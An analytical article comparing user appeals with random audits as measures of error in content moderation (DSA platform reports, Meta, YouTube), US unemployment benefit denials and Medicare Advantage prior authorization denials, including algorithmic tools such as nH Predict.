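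Sometimes an error harms people who have no part in the decision. Suppose a platform wrongly removes a post that warns of a faulty medical device. The author may not bother to appeal, and patients who would have read the warning will not know it existed. They cannot flag the post, as the target of a threat left online could, because they cannot see it. The weaker the link between the decision and the people it harms, the less anyone should rely on requests to reveal errors. An audit can also find these errors, although auditors who see only the file may underestimate the harm.

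More human review of the same kind does not catch the errors that reviewers share with the software. The reviewer in the store-card example would rely on the same wrong credit score as the software. Agarwal and colleagues describe what happens when the software, the staff who handle appeals and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way. The audit makes the system look more accurate than it is, and fewer decisions are reversed on appeal, so the two sources agree and nothing seems wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the agency's 10,000 errors come from a rule that everyone there misunderstands. Appeals against those decisions fail, and mandatory reviewers would miss the errors too. An audit of 400 decisions finds about 28 errors instead of 40, and the agency reports an error rate of 7%.

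Agarwal and colleagues suggest a more varied group of evaluators, deliberately difficult test cases and regular changes to the test material, but accept that these measures only reduce the problem. Someone outside the organisation may do better. If one of the 3,000 people goes to court and the court reads the rule correctly, the agency may have to change its practice for everyone. A single request can then correct more errors than thousands of random checks by the agency's own staff, but only if that person is willing to continue after losing the first appeal.

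## What platforms' moderation figures show

Online platforms publish some of the largest counts of appeals against automated decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms must report every six months how many complaints users made about their moderation and how the platforms ruled on them. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content before any human reviewed it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Other platforms mix software and staff in ways that are hard to separate, so their figures are a less direct guide to AI decisions.

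In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that made them. The platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. A reversal therefore usually means that a platform changed its decision about how its own terms applied.

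### How often users complain and win

Platforms first had to use a common reporting format for their reports on the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from these reports that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 11.8% at Snapchat, 46.2% at TikTok, 90.3% at Google Shopping and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes for them.

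YouTube's 9.6% looks odd beside the figures for the previous six months. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers January to June, lists about 490,000 complaints to YouTube, excluding those about ads. YouTube reversed 56% of the decisions that it either confirmed or reversed. For the next six months, the count was 7.0 million complaints. Including the 1.7 million complaints about YouTube ads would raise the earlier count to only about 2.2 million. A change in what Google counts seems a more likely explanation than a sharp rise in complaints, since the jump coincides with the new format.

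Google says most of YouTube's reversals in the first half concerned limits on a video's advertising income. For removed videos, Google's *Appeals* gives worldwide figures for one quarter, in which YouTube removed 9.46 million videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos, or 15% of the number appealed. YouTube's overturn rate could therefore be 10%, 15% or 56%, depending on which actions are included, even if the quality of its decisions never changed.

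The high reversal rates at shopping services don't necessarily mean that their software is worse. In the first half of 2025, 92% of Google Shopping's actions concerned what Google calls data defects. Google may reverse a decision because the seller sends new information, so some reversals probably reflect a better listing rather than a software mistake.

Calculating a request rate requires complaint and decision counts from the same platform and period. Google's report contains both for its services. For TikTok and Snapchat, the table below combines Maynard's complaint counts with action counts from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compiles them from the platforms' reports.

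| Service and half-year | Actions by the platform | Complaints | Request rate | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, first half of 2025 | 43.3 million | 2.16 million | 5.0% | 61% | 3.0% |
| YouTube without ads, first half | 52.6 million | 0.48 million | 0.9% | 56% | 0.5% |
| YouTube ads, first half | 50.8 million | 1.71 million | 3.4% | 36% | 1.2% |
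| Google Shopping, first half | 2,613 million | 1.77 million | 0.07% | 73% | 0.05% |
| TikTok, second half | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0% | 46% | 2.8% |
| Snapchat, second half | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7% | 12% | 0.1% |

In every row, at least 94% of the actions drew no complaint. The exact rates depend on what a platform counts as an action. When YouTube closes a channel, for example, it counts each of the channel's videos as an action, although the owner may complain only once. Leaving out those 9.7 million videos raises YouTube's request rate from 0.9% to 1.1%. For TikTok, Mobile Marketing Reads reports 112 million removals, less than half the number of actions in the table. Dividing by removals would raise TikTok's request rate to 14%, but some of the complaints may be about milder restrictions rather than removals.

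The request rate is at best an upper limit on the share of decisions that a human reviews after a complaint, because the DSA does not guarantee that a person decides each complaint. Google's median time to handle a complaint was under a day for both YouTube and Shopping.

Google Maps is a rare case where complaint figures can be compared with random checks. Google had people examine a random sample of users' contributions, such as reviews and photos, and they disagreed with the software's decision in 12% of cases (margin of error 8% to 19%). Google reversed only 3% of its actions on Maps after complaints. The two percentages are shares of different totals, because the sample also included contributions that the software allowed. Still, the true error rate for Maps is probably well above 3% and far below the 61% overturn rate.

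The sample also shows that the software does worst in Maltese, where it was right 72% of the time, compared with 76% in Irish and 93% in English. Few people write reviews in Maltese, so even if many of them complained, they would barely change the total of 2.16 million complaints. Google can look for this weakness by sampling enough contributions in each language.

Trujillo and colleagues list the precision of TikTok's automated moderation as 97.6%, which means that 2.4% of the software's removals and restrictions were wrong. Yet TikTok's reversals came to 2.8% of all its actions, slightly above that error rate. This does not prove the precision figure wrong, because the reversals may involve different decisions, including earlier removals, decisions by staff, or reported posts that TikTok left up. But a regulator could reasonably ask TikTok to match its reversals to the original decisions.

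### Why the records do not match

Platforms send a short statement of reasons for each moderation action to a public database run by the European Commission. Twice a year, the largest platforms also publish totals in a report. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the Commission promised that a common format would allow consistency checks between the two. Trujillo and colleagues made such checks for the eight largest social media platforms.

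The database and the platforms' own reports should show the same number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. Facebook's figures were fairly close, with 184 million actions in the database and 172 million in its report. TikTok had 169 million in the database and 259 million in its report. Snapchat had 0.69 million and 19.8 million, and YouTube had 0.17 million and 30 million, although YouTube's two figures for ads nearly agreed. X had none of these actions in the database and 20.9 million in its report.

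Some of the mismatch comes from missing or late entries. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days. Companies also interpret the categories differently. X files statements only about illegal content. Facebook and Instagram report heavy use of automation but marked no database entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems produce the database entries and the reports. They rated X worst of the eight platforms for its entries and among the best for its reports.

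A request rate can therefore be badly wrong if someone takes the complaints from one source and the actions from the other. Snapchat's rate would be 19% instead of 0.7%, and YouTube would appear to have about 41 complaints for every action. Even figures from a single source can combine very different cases. More than three-quarters of the database entries for Facebook and Instagram concern accounts, not posts. If many of those are fake accounts, whose owners seldom have grounds to complain, a single request rate for all of Meta's actions would be a poor measure of how often ordinary users request review.

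The same caution applies to the figures on misuse of the complaints system. The DSA tells platforms to temporarily stop handling complaints from users who often file manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube, and concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports.

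That may be a misreading. In its report for the first half, Google said that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain, and it listed no suspended users for the platform. It did count 114,362 appeals about YouTube ads that it had set aside as manifestly unfounded. The 1.52 million could also be complaints rather than people. If so, they would equal about a fifth of YouTube's 7.0 million complaints, and it would matter a good deal whether Google includes them in that total, because an unprocessed complaint raises the request rate without leading to human review.

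### Disputes that go to outside bodies

Very few users who lose a complaint take it to an outside settlement body. Maynard finds 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 failed complaints. Of the 7,770 that ended in a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Much of that share may come from cases in which nobody looked at the disputed content, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that platforms handle their own complaints badly.

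Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. A user submits a form at no charge, and staff check that the dispute is within the Centre's remit before asking the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre can decide in the user's favour by default, without judging whether the content broke a rule. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* shows how often this happens. Some figures in the table are approximate, and the account figures are the totals minus the other types of dispute.

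| Subject of the dispute | Decisions | Share decided by default | Overturn rate where staff reviewed the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | about 5,200 | about 97% | 35% |
| Removed content | nearly 1,800 | about two-thirds | 52% |
| Content left up | over 3,200 | about a third | 63% |
| All | 10,285 | 72% | 59% |

The Centre's overturn rate would be 88% instead of 59% if it counted defaults as defeats for the platform. There is no published count of defaults for all the EU's settlement bodies. If the bodies together also found for users in 59% of the cases they reviewed, defaults would have to make up about 65% of their decisions to produce Maynard's 85.5%. Defaults made up 72% of decisions at the Centre, so they could explain the whole difference between 59% and 85.5%.

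The timing fits this explanation. For the first half of 2025, the European Commission reported that settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Centre began to accept disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its most common type. But platforms may not all count defaults in the same way. Google's report for the same period includes only cases decided on the merits, and settlement bodies still fully or partly reversed Google's decision in 66 of 89, though 89 cases are too few to show much about the other platforms.

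The 59% is a better guide than the 85.5%, but it covers only people who heard of the Centre and persisted, and whose content the Centre could obtain. The Centre writes that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to send the last post that led to a suspension. If platforms more often sent posts when they expected to win, the true overturn rate for suspensions would be higher than 35%, but if their records were just incomplete, it might be about the same.

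YouTube told journalists that it had held content back because the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

A user who wins may still see no change, because the decisions do not bind platforms. Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude that Facebook had removed even though the parts its rules forbid were blurred. But Google reports that it implemented none of the decisions it received against it in the first half of 2025. The Centre reached more than 1,000 decisions for three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. A win by default is particularly weak because it gives the platform no reason to think the suspension was a mistake.

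Some AI companies also publish figures on the accounts they ban. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the appeals it grants. Readers can use these totals, like YouTube's, to calculate a request rate and an overturn rate, but not an error rate.

### Content that platforms leave up

Most complaints to platforms come from people whose own content or account the platform acted against, and few come from people whose reports it rejected. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its actions and 5,782 about reports it had rejected. *Report Appeals*, published by Tumblr's owner Automattic, lists 161 appeals by people who disagreed with a decision on their report. Automattic rejected 2, classed 159 as invalid and approved none.

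Disputes about content left up are much more common at Appeals Centre Europe, where they make up 39% of eligible cases. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 63% of those it reviewed, a higher rate than for any other type of dispute. The 63% rate can't be applied to everything people report, because organisations that specialise in hate speech brought many of the cases and presumably chose ones they expected to win. Three such groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed cases and won 68% of the cases they brought. Without their cases, the rate would be about 58%.

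Success also depended heavily on the subject. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech and 31% of those on alleged misinformation. The campaign group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, most of which concerned hate speech in Slovak. According to the Centre, this material had either got past the platforms' automatic filters or never been assessed. These cases are good evidence of weak moderation in Slovak, but they don't show how much Slovak hate speech remains online.

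A platform can estimate how much violating content people see by having reviewers check a random sample of views. YouTube calls the result its violative view rate, and Meta calls it prevalence. The method gives more weight to posts with large audiences, so it measures exposure rather than the number of violating posts. In the second quarter of 2025, 14 to 15 of every 10,000 YouTube views worldwide were of content that broke YouTube's rules, not counting spam. In the first quarter, the range was 10 to 12.

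Part of that rise may reflect stricter rules rather than worse videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that YouTube tightened its online gambling policy late in the first quarter, which raised the rate slightly. The rate also can't be used to tell whether YouTube removed too much, because nobody can view a removed video.

Sampling views is also more informative than the accuracy figures in DSA reports. Facebook's report for the second half of 2025 put the accuracy of its automated moderation at 100% after rounding, as Trujillo and colleagues show, but the software caught only 52% of violating content. Both figures can be true because so little content breaks the rules. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break them, and the software removes 520 of those along with 22 harmless posts. It has made 502 mistakes, including the 480 violating posts it missed,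 but it was still right about 99.95% of all posts.

### Meta's turn to user reports

To reduce wrongful removals, Meta decided in January 2025 to change how it finds violations on Facebook and Instagram. Its software would still search for illegal content and severe violations, but the company would rely more on people to report less severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

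Wrongful removals seem to have become less common. By the end of March, Meta had cut mistakes in the United States by half, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. However, these figures don't show whether a smaller share of removals were wrong. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that enforces less will make fewer mistakes anyway. If Meta halved its removals and the same share were wrong, the number of mistakes would also halve.

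Meta's later figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, partly address this objection. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people check samples of the content it acted on. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third decides if they disagree. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). So the share of removals that are wrong has probably fallen from between 10% and 20% to about 8% or 9%. That is a much smaller improvement than 75%, a figure that covered only the United States and measured the number of mistakes rather than their share of removals.

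Appeals would have been a poor way to track this change. Meta reports that the amount of content appealed and restored fell in early 2025, but that could be simply because Meta removed less. The samples do suggest that the decisions themselves became more accurate.

The effect on harmful content is harder to judge. In the first quarter after the change, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases mainly to more people sharing such material, and the second also to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It found little change in most other kinds of violation.

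Violent and graphic content on Facebook has since become more prevalent, at 0.19–0.20% of views in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. That is about three times the level before the change, but Meta changed how it trained reviewers in the third quarter of 2025, which affected how they labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would also start using AI to measure prevalence. Meta attributes the most recent increase to world events. Adult nudity became less common in the first half of 2026, after Meta used large language models to find more of it.

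Meta changed several things at once, so even a consistent measure could not isolate the effect of relying on user reports. It turned off some automated systems, raised the confidence threshold for removals by others, and added layers of review. It also loosened its rules on hate speech, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Content the rules now allow no longer counts as a violation, which lowers the measured prevalence of violations even if users see as much of that content as before.

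An average over billions of views can also hide harm to a small group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report on abusive comments aimed at US politicians before and after the change. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. These are counts, not shares of all comments, and politics may have become angrier for other reasons. But an increase of that size could be devastating for the politicians targeted while barely affecting prevalence.

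There is a reasonable case for relying on user reports to find bullying in particular. Meta argues in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that software has trouble recognising bullying because it is so personal. A remark that looks friendly to a stranger may be cruel to someone who knows its history. But relying on reports works only if the target sees the remark and finds it easy to report, and surveys suggest that many users do not flag what they see. It also does not help with content that all its viewers enjoy.

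Reporting may also be harder than it should be. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram make users go through unnecessary steps to report illegal content, according to the American Society of International Law. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission also provisionally found fault with Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions. If the final decision confirms the finding on reporting, Meta will have come to depend more on user reports while making illegal content needlessly difficult to report.

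### Appeals against a whole system

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when most of its reviewers could not work as usual, YouTube chose to let software remove more content without a human check rather than remove less. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that removals more than doubled from the first quarter of 2020 to the second. They more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube knowingly accepted more mistakes.

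The number of appeals also doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, as one would expect if decisions had become less accurate. But users still appealed less than 3% of removals, so successful appeals reversed less than 1.5% of them. Appeals grew no faster than removals, so users do not seem to have become more likely to appeal, even though their chances of success had doubled. One reason may be that creators had less to gain from an appeal, because YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that software removed without human review.

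The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that individual appeals are a poor way to oversee choices like these. In Douek's view, much of what determines which posts stay up happens before anyone applies a rule to a particular post, when a company writes its rules, decides how confident its software must be before removing a post, and chooses where to spend money on staff. A user can appeal a removal but not the confidence threshold behind it. Douek thinks regulators tend to imagine moderation as a kind of court, where someone applies a rule to a post and its author can ask for another hearing, and would have them concentrate on the earlier choices instead. Companies would, for example, have to keep moderation staff apart from colleagues with commercial or political interests in the outcome, publish plans for how they will moderate, and report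 on whether they followed them.

YouTube's experience in 2020 supports much of this, and Meta's does too. A single decision about how YouTube used its software more than doubled removals, and appeals reversed only a small fraction of them. Meta reduced its mistakes by changing thresholds and turning off faulty systems that it had found through audits.

Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that few experts hold the simple view Douek attacks. Even if Klonick is right about those experts, Douek could still be right about appeals. A more practical objection is that appeals serve purposes besides oversight. The Czech photographer wanted a picture restored. A better threshold for future pictures would not have done that, and a random audit would have been very unlikely to select that photo.

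Appeals can also reveal a faulty system if somebody collects enough of them. The three campaign groups did this by bringing hundreds of similar disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, which passed examples to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. But this takes an organisation with time and expertise, and it finds problems only where one is looking.

Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their services and undergo an independent audit at least once a year, as well as handle complaints, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The link between complaints and these wider checks is weaker. Google's report lists 1.3 million reversed decisions on Maps in six months, but not how many of them led the company to look for the same mistake in decisions that nobody had appealed.

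## Random audits of benefit and insurance decisions compared with appeals

Few platforms let outsiders compare appeals with a random check of the same decisions. Some American benefit and insurance programmes come closer to allowing this, because auditors have examined random samples of refusals. Officials, insurers' staff and conventional software made most of these decisions, so the error rates are a poor guide to AI decisions. The gap between which refusals are wrong and which are appealed is probably a better guide, because it depends on what refused people know and how hard it is to appeal, whether or not AI made the decision.

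### Refusals of unemployment benefits

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance program under federal supervision and can deny a claim for three kinds of reasons. In a monetary denial, the state finds that the worker earned too little or worked too few hours before the claim. A separation denial is based on how the job ended, for example because the worker quit without good cause. A nonseparation denial is based on what happened afterwards, such as a failure to look for work or to report on time.

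Under the Denied Claims Accuracy programme, which began in August 2001, each state randomly selects about 150 denials of each type every year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Investigators start with the case file and seek new evidence from the worker, former employers and anyone else who might know what happened. They then decide whether the state applied its own law correctly. They examine only the reason the state denied the claim, so a denial can count as wrong even when another rule would have barred payment.

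*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, reports the national results for 2023. Investigators found that 11.26% of monetary denials, 11.05% of separation denials and 12.94% of nonseparation denials were wrong. The samples represented about 6.1 million denials, so these rates imply that about 743,000, or 12%, were wrong.

The new evidence matters a good deal because in 45% of the wrong monetary denials, the state agency had followed its normal procedure and had no way to detect the mistake. For example, an employer may have treated a worker as an independent contractor, so the wages never appeared in the state's records. A second official with the same file would presumably have made the same mistake. In half of the wrong separation denials, by contrast, the agency had noticed the problem but dealt with it incorrectly,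 which a careful second reader might have corrected.

Investigators can't always get the worker's side. In 2024 they completed 98% of their cases, but they did not interview the claimant in 56% of the monetary cases, 50% of the separation cases and 41% of the nonseparation cases. A payroll record can settle how much someone earned, but an employer's account alone is a weak basis for deciding why someone quit. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* explains that federal regulations require the states to carry out the audits, so the investigators work for the agencies whose denials they check. The missing interviews and the investigators' ties to the agencies both suggest that the true error rates could be somewhat higher.

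A single state's figures are rough, because a sample of 150 cases has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way when the error rate is near 12%. Some differences are too large to be due to chance. New Mexico's error rate for monetary denials fell from 52.63% in 2019 to 15.81% in 2023. California's error rates in 2023 were 26% for monetary, 23% for separation and 36% for nonseparation denials. But state laws differ, and even a well-run office will make more mistakes when a rule is hard to apply.

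The definition of an error can matter even more than the sample size. Investigators found some error in 97% of California's monetary denials, mostly because the agency had mishandled a second calculation based on a different period of earnings. Most of these workers did not qualify anyway, so only 26% of the denials reached the wrong result. An appeal body that reversed decisions for faulty procedure would publish a very different overturn rate from one that looked only at the result, even if both heard the same cases.

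### How many wrong refusals someone had already caught

The programme also produces an "adjusted" rate, which the U.S. Department of Labor defines as excluding wrong denials that the agency corrected, or that an appeal reversed, before the investigators finished the case. If 12% of a state's denials were wrong and the adjusted rate was 9%, the agency or an appeal had already corrected a quarter of the wrong denials. The department's guidance shows both rates for a "State ZZ", but those tables are samples of the report's layout, not results.

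The first such comparison came from a pilot in Nebraska, New Jersey, South Carolina, West Virginia and Wisconsin in 1997 and 1998. The federal government had checked benefit payments at random since 1987, but nobody knew how often states wrongly denied benefits. *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2001) describes how each state took four denials of each kind a week until it had 200, and had experienced staff investigate them. The last column below is calculated from the paper's rounded rates.

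| Kind of denial | Wrong when issued | Still wrong after appeals and agency corrections | Share of wrong denials already corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 16% | 11% | about 31% |
| Separation | 8.7% | over 6% | less than 31% |
| Nonseparation | 15% | 13% | about 13% |

So roughly seven in ten wrong monetary denials and nearly nine in ten wrong nonseparation denials were still in force when the investigators finished. Woodbury and Vroman estimated that wrong denials cost workers nationwide $565 million to $625 million in fiscal year 1998, just over 3% of all regular benefits.

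The last column is only a rough guide to how well appeals work. It includes corrections that agencies made on their own, so appeals alone must account for less than it shows. But it leaves out appeals that workers won after the investigation ended. Under the current programme, states are supposed to finish 85% of their investigations within 90 days, so a worker who wins in the fifth month will usually still appear in the adjusted rate as wrongly denied. The column also leaves out wrong denials that an appeal body examined and upheld, which count towards the coverage of errors.

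More recent figures show the agencies' own corrections separately. In 2023 agencies had resolved 13% of the wrong monetary denials, 10% of the wrong nonseparation denials and 2% of the wrong separation denials by the time the investigation ended. In total, that was about 69,000 of the 743,000, or 9%. If agencies rarely correct separation denials on their own, most of the corrections in the pilot's second row probably came from appeals. This is plausible because workers know why they left a job but may know little about how the state counted their wages. The comparison is loose, though, because the pilot covered only five states and took place about 25 years earlier.

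O'Rourke reports that, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, half of the decisions appealed in the state were overturned, about twice the rate in other states. Combining the random audit's results for the three kinds of denial suggests that about 29% of California's denials were wrong in 2023, well below the overturn rate. But the audit's national figure was 12%, so California's high overturn rate did reflect a real weakness. One state is not enough to show that overturn rates generally rank agencies correctly, but an unusually high rate is still a good reason to order an audit.

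Overturn rates for unemployment benefits also need some care because employers can appeal when the state pays a former worker. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* lists these cases separately from workers' appeals. Employers' unemployment tax generally depends on the benefits their former staff receive, so they have an interest in challenging mistakes in the claimant's favour. Few automated decisions involve anyone with such an interest.

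Finding a wrong denial does not always get the worker paid. In 2023 the state or the federal department paid in about two-thirds of the wrong monetary denials that investigators found, and in fewer than half of the other two kinds. Some workers were disqualified for another reason. Others had stopped filing weekly claims after the refusal, and a state pays only for weeks the worker claimed. In Georgia, an audit can come too late to help the worker, as an appeal can, because the state's rules make old decisions final. Those rules probably explain why Georgia could not pay in three-quarters of its wrong monetary denials.

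Investigators completed reviews of 22,914 denials in 2023, less than 0.4% of the total, so the audit is more useful for tracing causes than for correcting individual mistakes. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in monetary denials. A state that corrected such records could prevent mistakes for workers who would never have appealed.

The same method could settle questions about new software. The Century Foundation, a think tank, found that states that modernised their unemployment systems went on to deny more claims. O'Rourke notes that nobody knows whether more of those denials are wrong. New software can introduce errors, as it did in Michigan's automated fraud findings. A state could check by comparing random samples of denials from before and after the change. Appeals would be much less reliable evidence, because a new system usually comes with new notices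 and forms, which change how many people appeal.

### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the US government pays for in place of its own Medicare cover, mostly for people over 65. Many treatments require prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before the patient has the treatment. The plans must cover whatever original Medicare would, so an outside auditor can check a denial against that standard.

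*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022) is an audit by the US health department's inspector general of 250 prior authorization denials, drawn at random from those that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians examined the case files and concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so original Medicare would probably have covered the treatment.

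Appeals give a very different impression. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage (MA) insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026).

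| | Random sample | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Denials issued | One week of June 2019, by 15 large insurers | All of 2024 |
| Who chose the cases | Chance | Patients and their doctors |
| Number of cases | 250 | About 470,000 |
| Evidence | The insurer's case file | The file and anything new that the patient or doctor sent |
| Result | 13% met Medicare's coverage rules | Insurers overturned 80.7% |

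Applying the overturn rate to all 4.1 million denials would give 3.3 million mistakes, while applying the audit's 13% would give about 530,000. Both percentages could easily be right for the cases they describe, because doctors have little reason to appeal when they expect to lose. A doctor who knows the patient's condition and the coverage rules is much better placed to identify a wrong denial than a shopper who was refused a store card.

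The two results are much closer when reversals are measured as a share of all denials. Insurers overturned about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9.3% of the denials were wrong, which is not far below the audit's estimate. That estimate is also imprecise. A simple random sample of 250 with a result of 13% would be consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 17%, though the inspector general's sample design was slightly more complicated.

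The share of wrong denials that appeals corrected is uncertain, because some reversals did not correct mistakes as defined in the audit. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan, the insurer may be right to refuse the request and right to approve it when the scan arrives. The inspector general's experts counted a denial for missing documents as wrong only if the file already contained enough evidence. Dividing all 380,000 reversals by the 530,000 wrong denials gives about 71%, far higher than the share for unemployment benefits, but if half of the reversals followed new evidence, the share would be only about 36%. The audit is also five years older than the appeals, and insurers may have become more or less accurate since then.

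The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* (2024) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied just over 2 million requests in 2021. In 2024, they denied about twice as many. If patients had kept appealing at the same rate and with the same success, the number of overturned denials would also have roughly doubled, even with no change in insurers' accuracy. A new random sample could show whether the additional denials were any worse than the old ones.

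The inspector general's office also examined 250 refusals to pay doctors and hospitals for care they had already provided, and found that insurers should have paid in 18% of these cases. Some mistakes happened because staff overlooked a document, and others because the insurer had set up its claims software wrongly or failed to update it. A common cause of mistaken prior authorization denials was that insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A patient who received a clear explanation of such a denial might well conclude that it was correct. The audit caught these errors because the experts compared the decisions with Medicare's rules instead of the insurers' criteria.

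### Marketplace plans, where almost nobody appeals

Americans who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace under the Affordable Care Act, appeal much less. In 2024, insurers there denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks and 37% of claims from others, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The in-network rate ranged from 3% to 36% depending on the insurer. In the edition covering 2023, KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials.

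By those figures, appeals reversed fewer than one denial in 200. That share is a minimum for the error rate, but it is too low to be very informative. A random audit of marketplace denials could give a better estimate, but none seems to have been published.

The Medicare Advantage figures can't fill the gap, because they cover different decisions. KFF's marketplace data mostly cover bills for care the patient has already had. Insurers gave lack of medical necessity as the reason for only about 6% of in-network denials in 2023. Many of the others were administrative, such as denials of duplicate claims or claims that lacked a code. A clinic can often fix such a claim by sending it again, which isn't counted as an appeal.

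Patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can ask an independent reviewer to look at some kinds of denial. KFF reports that they did so at least 5,881 times in 2024, or for 4% of the appeals that insurers had rejected. Even for this small share, KFF couldn't calculate how often the reviewers sided with the insurer, because the published data leave out small numbers to protect privacy.

### What is known about algorithms in these denials

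None of these counts separates denials that involved an algorithm from the rest. Insurers use software for tasks ranging from checking billing codes to predicting how long a patient will need care, and they rarely disclose how much a prediction contributed to a particular denial. Most of the evidence on this comes from investigations and lawsuits.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), in *Refusal of Recovery*, examined prior authorization for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, as it automated more of the process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed to the increase. But the subcommittee had no random sample of the denials, so it could not tell whether the additional ones were mistakes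 or correct refusals of requests that staff would previously have approved.

In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families of UnitedHealthcare patients claim that the company used a tool called nH Predict to end payment for such care too early. The tool estimates a patient's length of stay from the records of similar patients. The families put the tool's error rate at over 90% because that share of appealed denials was reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides staff and families and does not make coverage decisions.

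If both of the complaint's figures are right, successful appeals show that about 0.18% of the denials were wrong, and unsuccessful ones suggest that about 0.02% were correct. The appeals don't show whether the other 99.8% were correct. To test the families' claim, physicians outside the company would have to check a random sample of denials against the medical records.

Federal rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary, so these denials were not supposed to be fully automated. Since 2024, insurers must also base such decisions on the patient's own circumstances, not only on predictions from other patients' records. The 80.7% of appealed denials that insurers overturned will therefore include many that a professional had already reviewed, at least nominally.

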